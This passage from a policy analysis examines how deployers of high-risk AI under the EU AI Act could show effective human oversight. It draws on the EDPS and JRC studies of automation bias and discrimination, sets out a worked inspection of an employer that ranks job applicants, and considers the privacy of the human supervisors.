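One clause of the draft is headed "Testing for automation bias". Requiring such a test would go further than making supervisors aware of the bias, but the clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to set detailed sample sizes and pass marks. According to DIN, the draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, so a provider might run the test before selling the software, on people other than the employer's recruiters. Even a final standard would create a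 presumption of conformity only with the requirements for the system's design, including those in Articles 12 and 14, not with the deployer's duties under Article 26.

So neither the Act nor the draft guidelines set a minimum detection rate, and the draft standard looks unlikely to set one for deployers.

### The EDPS's definition of effective oversight

The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which described the Polish job centres and Robodebt, sets a more demanding goal. It defines oversight as meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. To show that its oversight is effective in this sense, a deployer needs evidence of what difference the supervisor made, not just attendance, training or approval records. The paper does not claim to interpret the law.

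Much of the paper is about mistaken assumptions, including the belief that explaining a system's output always helps supervisors. In one study it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for fictional patients. When software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A provider that adds such explanations to help supervisors interpret the output, as Article 14 requires, could make those supervisors worse at catching errors.

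The EDPS recommends regular external audits. One audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. Like any approval rate, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system was wrong, and the EDPS treats it as a reason to ask further questions. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself.

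Auditing a sample of past decisions takes less work than checking every one, but the EDPS warns that such audits find errors only after they have taken effect, and may miss those affecting people outside the sample. The EDPS concludes that standard metrics for oversight are urgently needed.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran the experiment with recruitment and lending professionals that the EDPS cites. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination.

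They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the part of applicants. The participants added up numbers for five minutes, to represent work, and then decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers used the results to train two types of AI to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" type used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" type ignored both characteristics.

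Next, 1,411 professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They saw each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair type and 477 had the generic type. The researchers told them which type they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate. Their pay depended partly on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

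The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. A log would show them overruling the AI in about 45 per cent of those cases, which could look like vigorous supervision. Yet most would have earned more by always following the AI, and the group earned no more with it than without it. The rate of overruling, high or low, therefore proves little about the quality of supervision unless somebody knows which decisions were right.

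The experiment was artificial, since the professionals earned only a few euros, knew just six facts about each applicant and never learned whether they had chosen well. People may follow AI more closely in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people's hiring choices mirrored the AI's bias.

In follow-up interviews, some of the JRC's participants asked for feedback on their decisions and for guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance, which employers would have to collect.

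### Inspecting an employer that ranks job applicants

Suppose that in 2028 a private company buys a system to rank job applicants. Over six months the company receives 12,000 applications, and the system recommends rejecting 10,000 of them. Two recruiters review these recommendations, accept 9,800 and invite the other 200 people to interviews. The company says its recruiters make every decision.

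An inspector could ask for these records:

| Record | Does the Act require it? | What it would show | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Yes, from the provider | How recruiters should use the system, and its declared accuracy | Whether they followed the instructions |
| Evidence of who supervises, their training and their authority | The Act requires the assignment but no particular document | Who could overrule the system on paper | Whether managers discouraged it |
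| System logs | Yes | When the system ran and, depending on its design, each score and decision | Whether anyone read the application |
| Notices to applicants | The Act requires the company to inform them | That applicants knew about the system | Whether anyone reviewed their case properly |
| Reports of risks and serious incidents | Yes, if the company identifies any | That somebody noticed a problem and passed it on | Problems that nobody noticed |
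| Hours spent reviewing | No | The capacity ceiling | How the time was divided between applicants |
| Reasons for overruling or agreeing | No | What recruiters say they considered | Whether they wrote the reasons afterwards |
| Results of test applications | No | The detection rate for the errors tested | Performance on other errors |

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends keeping evidence of a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, where the reviewer takes a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. It says an organisational chart would not be enough. It adds that medium-sized companies often have a record-keeping policy but can't prove that it covers their AI systems. A public employer would also have to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and describe its oversight measures, but most private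 employers would not.

If the recruiters spent 400 hours on the recommended rejections, they averaged at most 144 seconds on each. That might be enough to check for a required licence, but not to read a long application closely. The 200 reversals show that the recruiters had some real authority, but not how many good applicants they missed.

To estimate that number, the inspector could ask outside recruiters to read 300 of the 9,800 accepted rejections without seeing the system's scores. If they would have interviewed 36 of the applicants, or 12 per cent, then the company wrongly rejected about 1,176 people by their standard. Assuming that all 200 reversals were correct, its recruiters caught

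200 ÷ (200 + 1,176) ≈ 15 per cent

of the system's mistaken rejections. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate would probably lie between 11 and 19 per cent.

But hiring seldom has one right answer. If two outside recruiters would disagree about 10 per cent of these applicants, much of the 12 per cent may reflect differences in judgment. The inspector should therefore have two people read each application separately. Nobody can check their verdicts against job performance, because the company never hired the applicants it rejected. The inspector would also need the applications themselves, which the company may have deleted to protect applicants' privacy.

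Discrimination is easier to test. The inspector could submit pairs of fictional applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. If the system repeatedly ranks the woman lower and the recruiters accept the result, supervision has failed to correct that bias, whatever the right hiring decision was. The test would reveal little about other biases, such as bias against people with employment gaps.

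### Whether to require evidence of performance

A company could formally comply with Article 26 while its supervisors catch almost none of the AI's errors. The EDPS fears that without ways to measure performance, oversight could become a formality. The experts and policymakers consulted in the JRC project also wanted to assess outcomes, not only compliance with rules. Langer and colleagues suggest measuring how often supervisors detect and overrule wrong outputs, and expect that organisations will have to evaluate oversight repeatedly to make it effective.

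Anthropic objects that compulsory approvals add friction without necessarily adding safety. This may hold in hiring too, since the JRC's professionals did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. But the objection is to prescribing a procedure. A law could instead require evidence of performance and let the company choose whether to approve each decision, review samples or do something else, provided it could show how many errors it caught.

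Other objections to a performance rule are stronger. A test with 59 planted errors can support a claim of 95 per cent detection, but a company with 300 applications a year would have to add about one test application for every five real ones to reach that number. The provider could pool results from many small customers, but the average would be weak evidence about any one of them. A single pass mark also would not suit both a system that schedules interviews and one that rejects people, and Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk.

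A reasonable compromise would be to require large deployers to test their supervisors and report the results to the authorities, without setting a pass mark at first. If the detection rate turned out to be very low, the authorities could then insist on safer software instead of relying on supervisors.

### The privacy of supervisors

A log that names each recruiter and times each decision is also a detailed record of the recruiters' working days. EU data-protection law covers that record, so the company needs a legitimate reason to collect it and should keep no more than it needs. The draft logging standard has a clause on protecting logs and privacy, but employers will still have to decide how closely to watch their staff.

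The AI Act restricts some monitoring of workers. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, though it does not treat fatigue as an emotion. It also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, so a company that used AI to score how attentively its recruiters worked might have to assign someone to supervise that system too.

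Less intrusive monitoring can be more informative. In the Python study, gaze and heart rate were poor predictors of who fixed the hidden defects. Test applications need no camera and show more about whether recruiters catch errors. But they also produce a score for each employee, which can be unfair if it is based on only a few tests. Given five tests, a recruiter who catches 80 per cent of errors would miss at least two about a quarter of the time.

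The company could report results to the authority for the whole team and use individual results only for training until it has enough of them. This would protect employees but might hide one who never checks anything. Publishing individual scores without names would help in a large team, but in a team of two, colleagues could easily guess whose score was whose.

Detailed records also make it easier to blame the supervisor for a failure that the employer caused. The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats and wants investigators to examine the system's design and working conditions. An inspector who asks which recruiter approved a decision should therefore also ask how many cases that recruiter had to review that day, what targets they had, and how managers treated colleagues who overruled the system.
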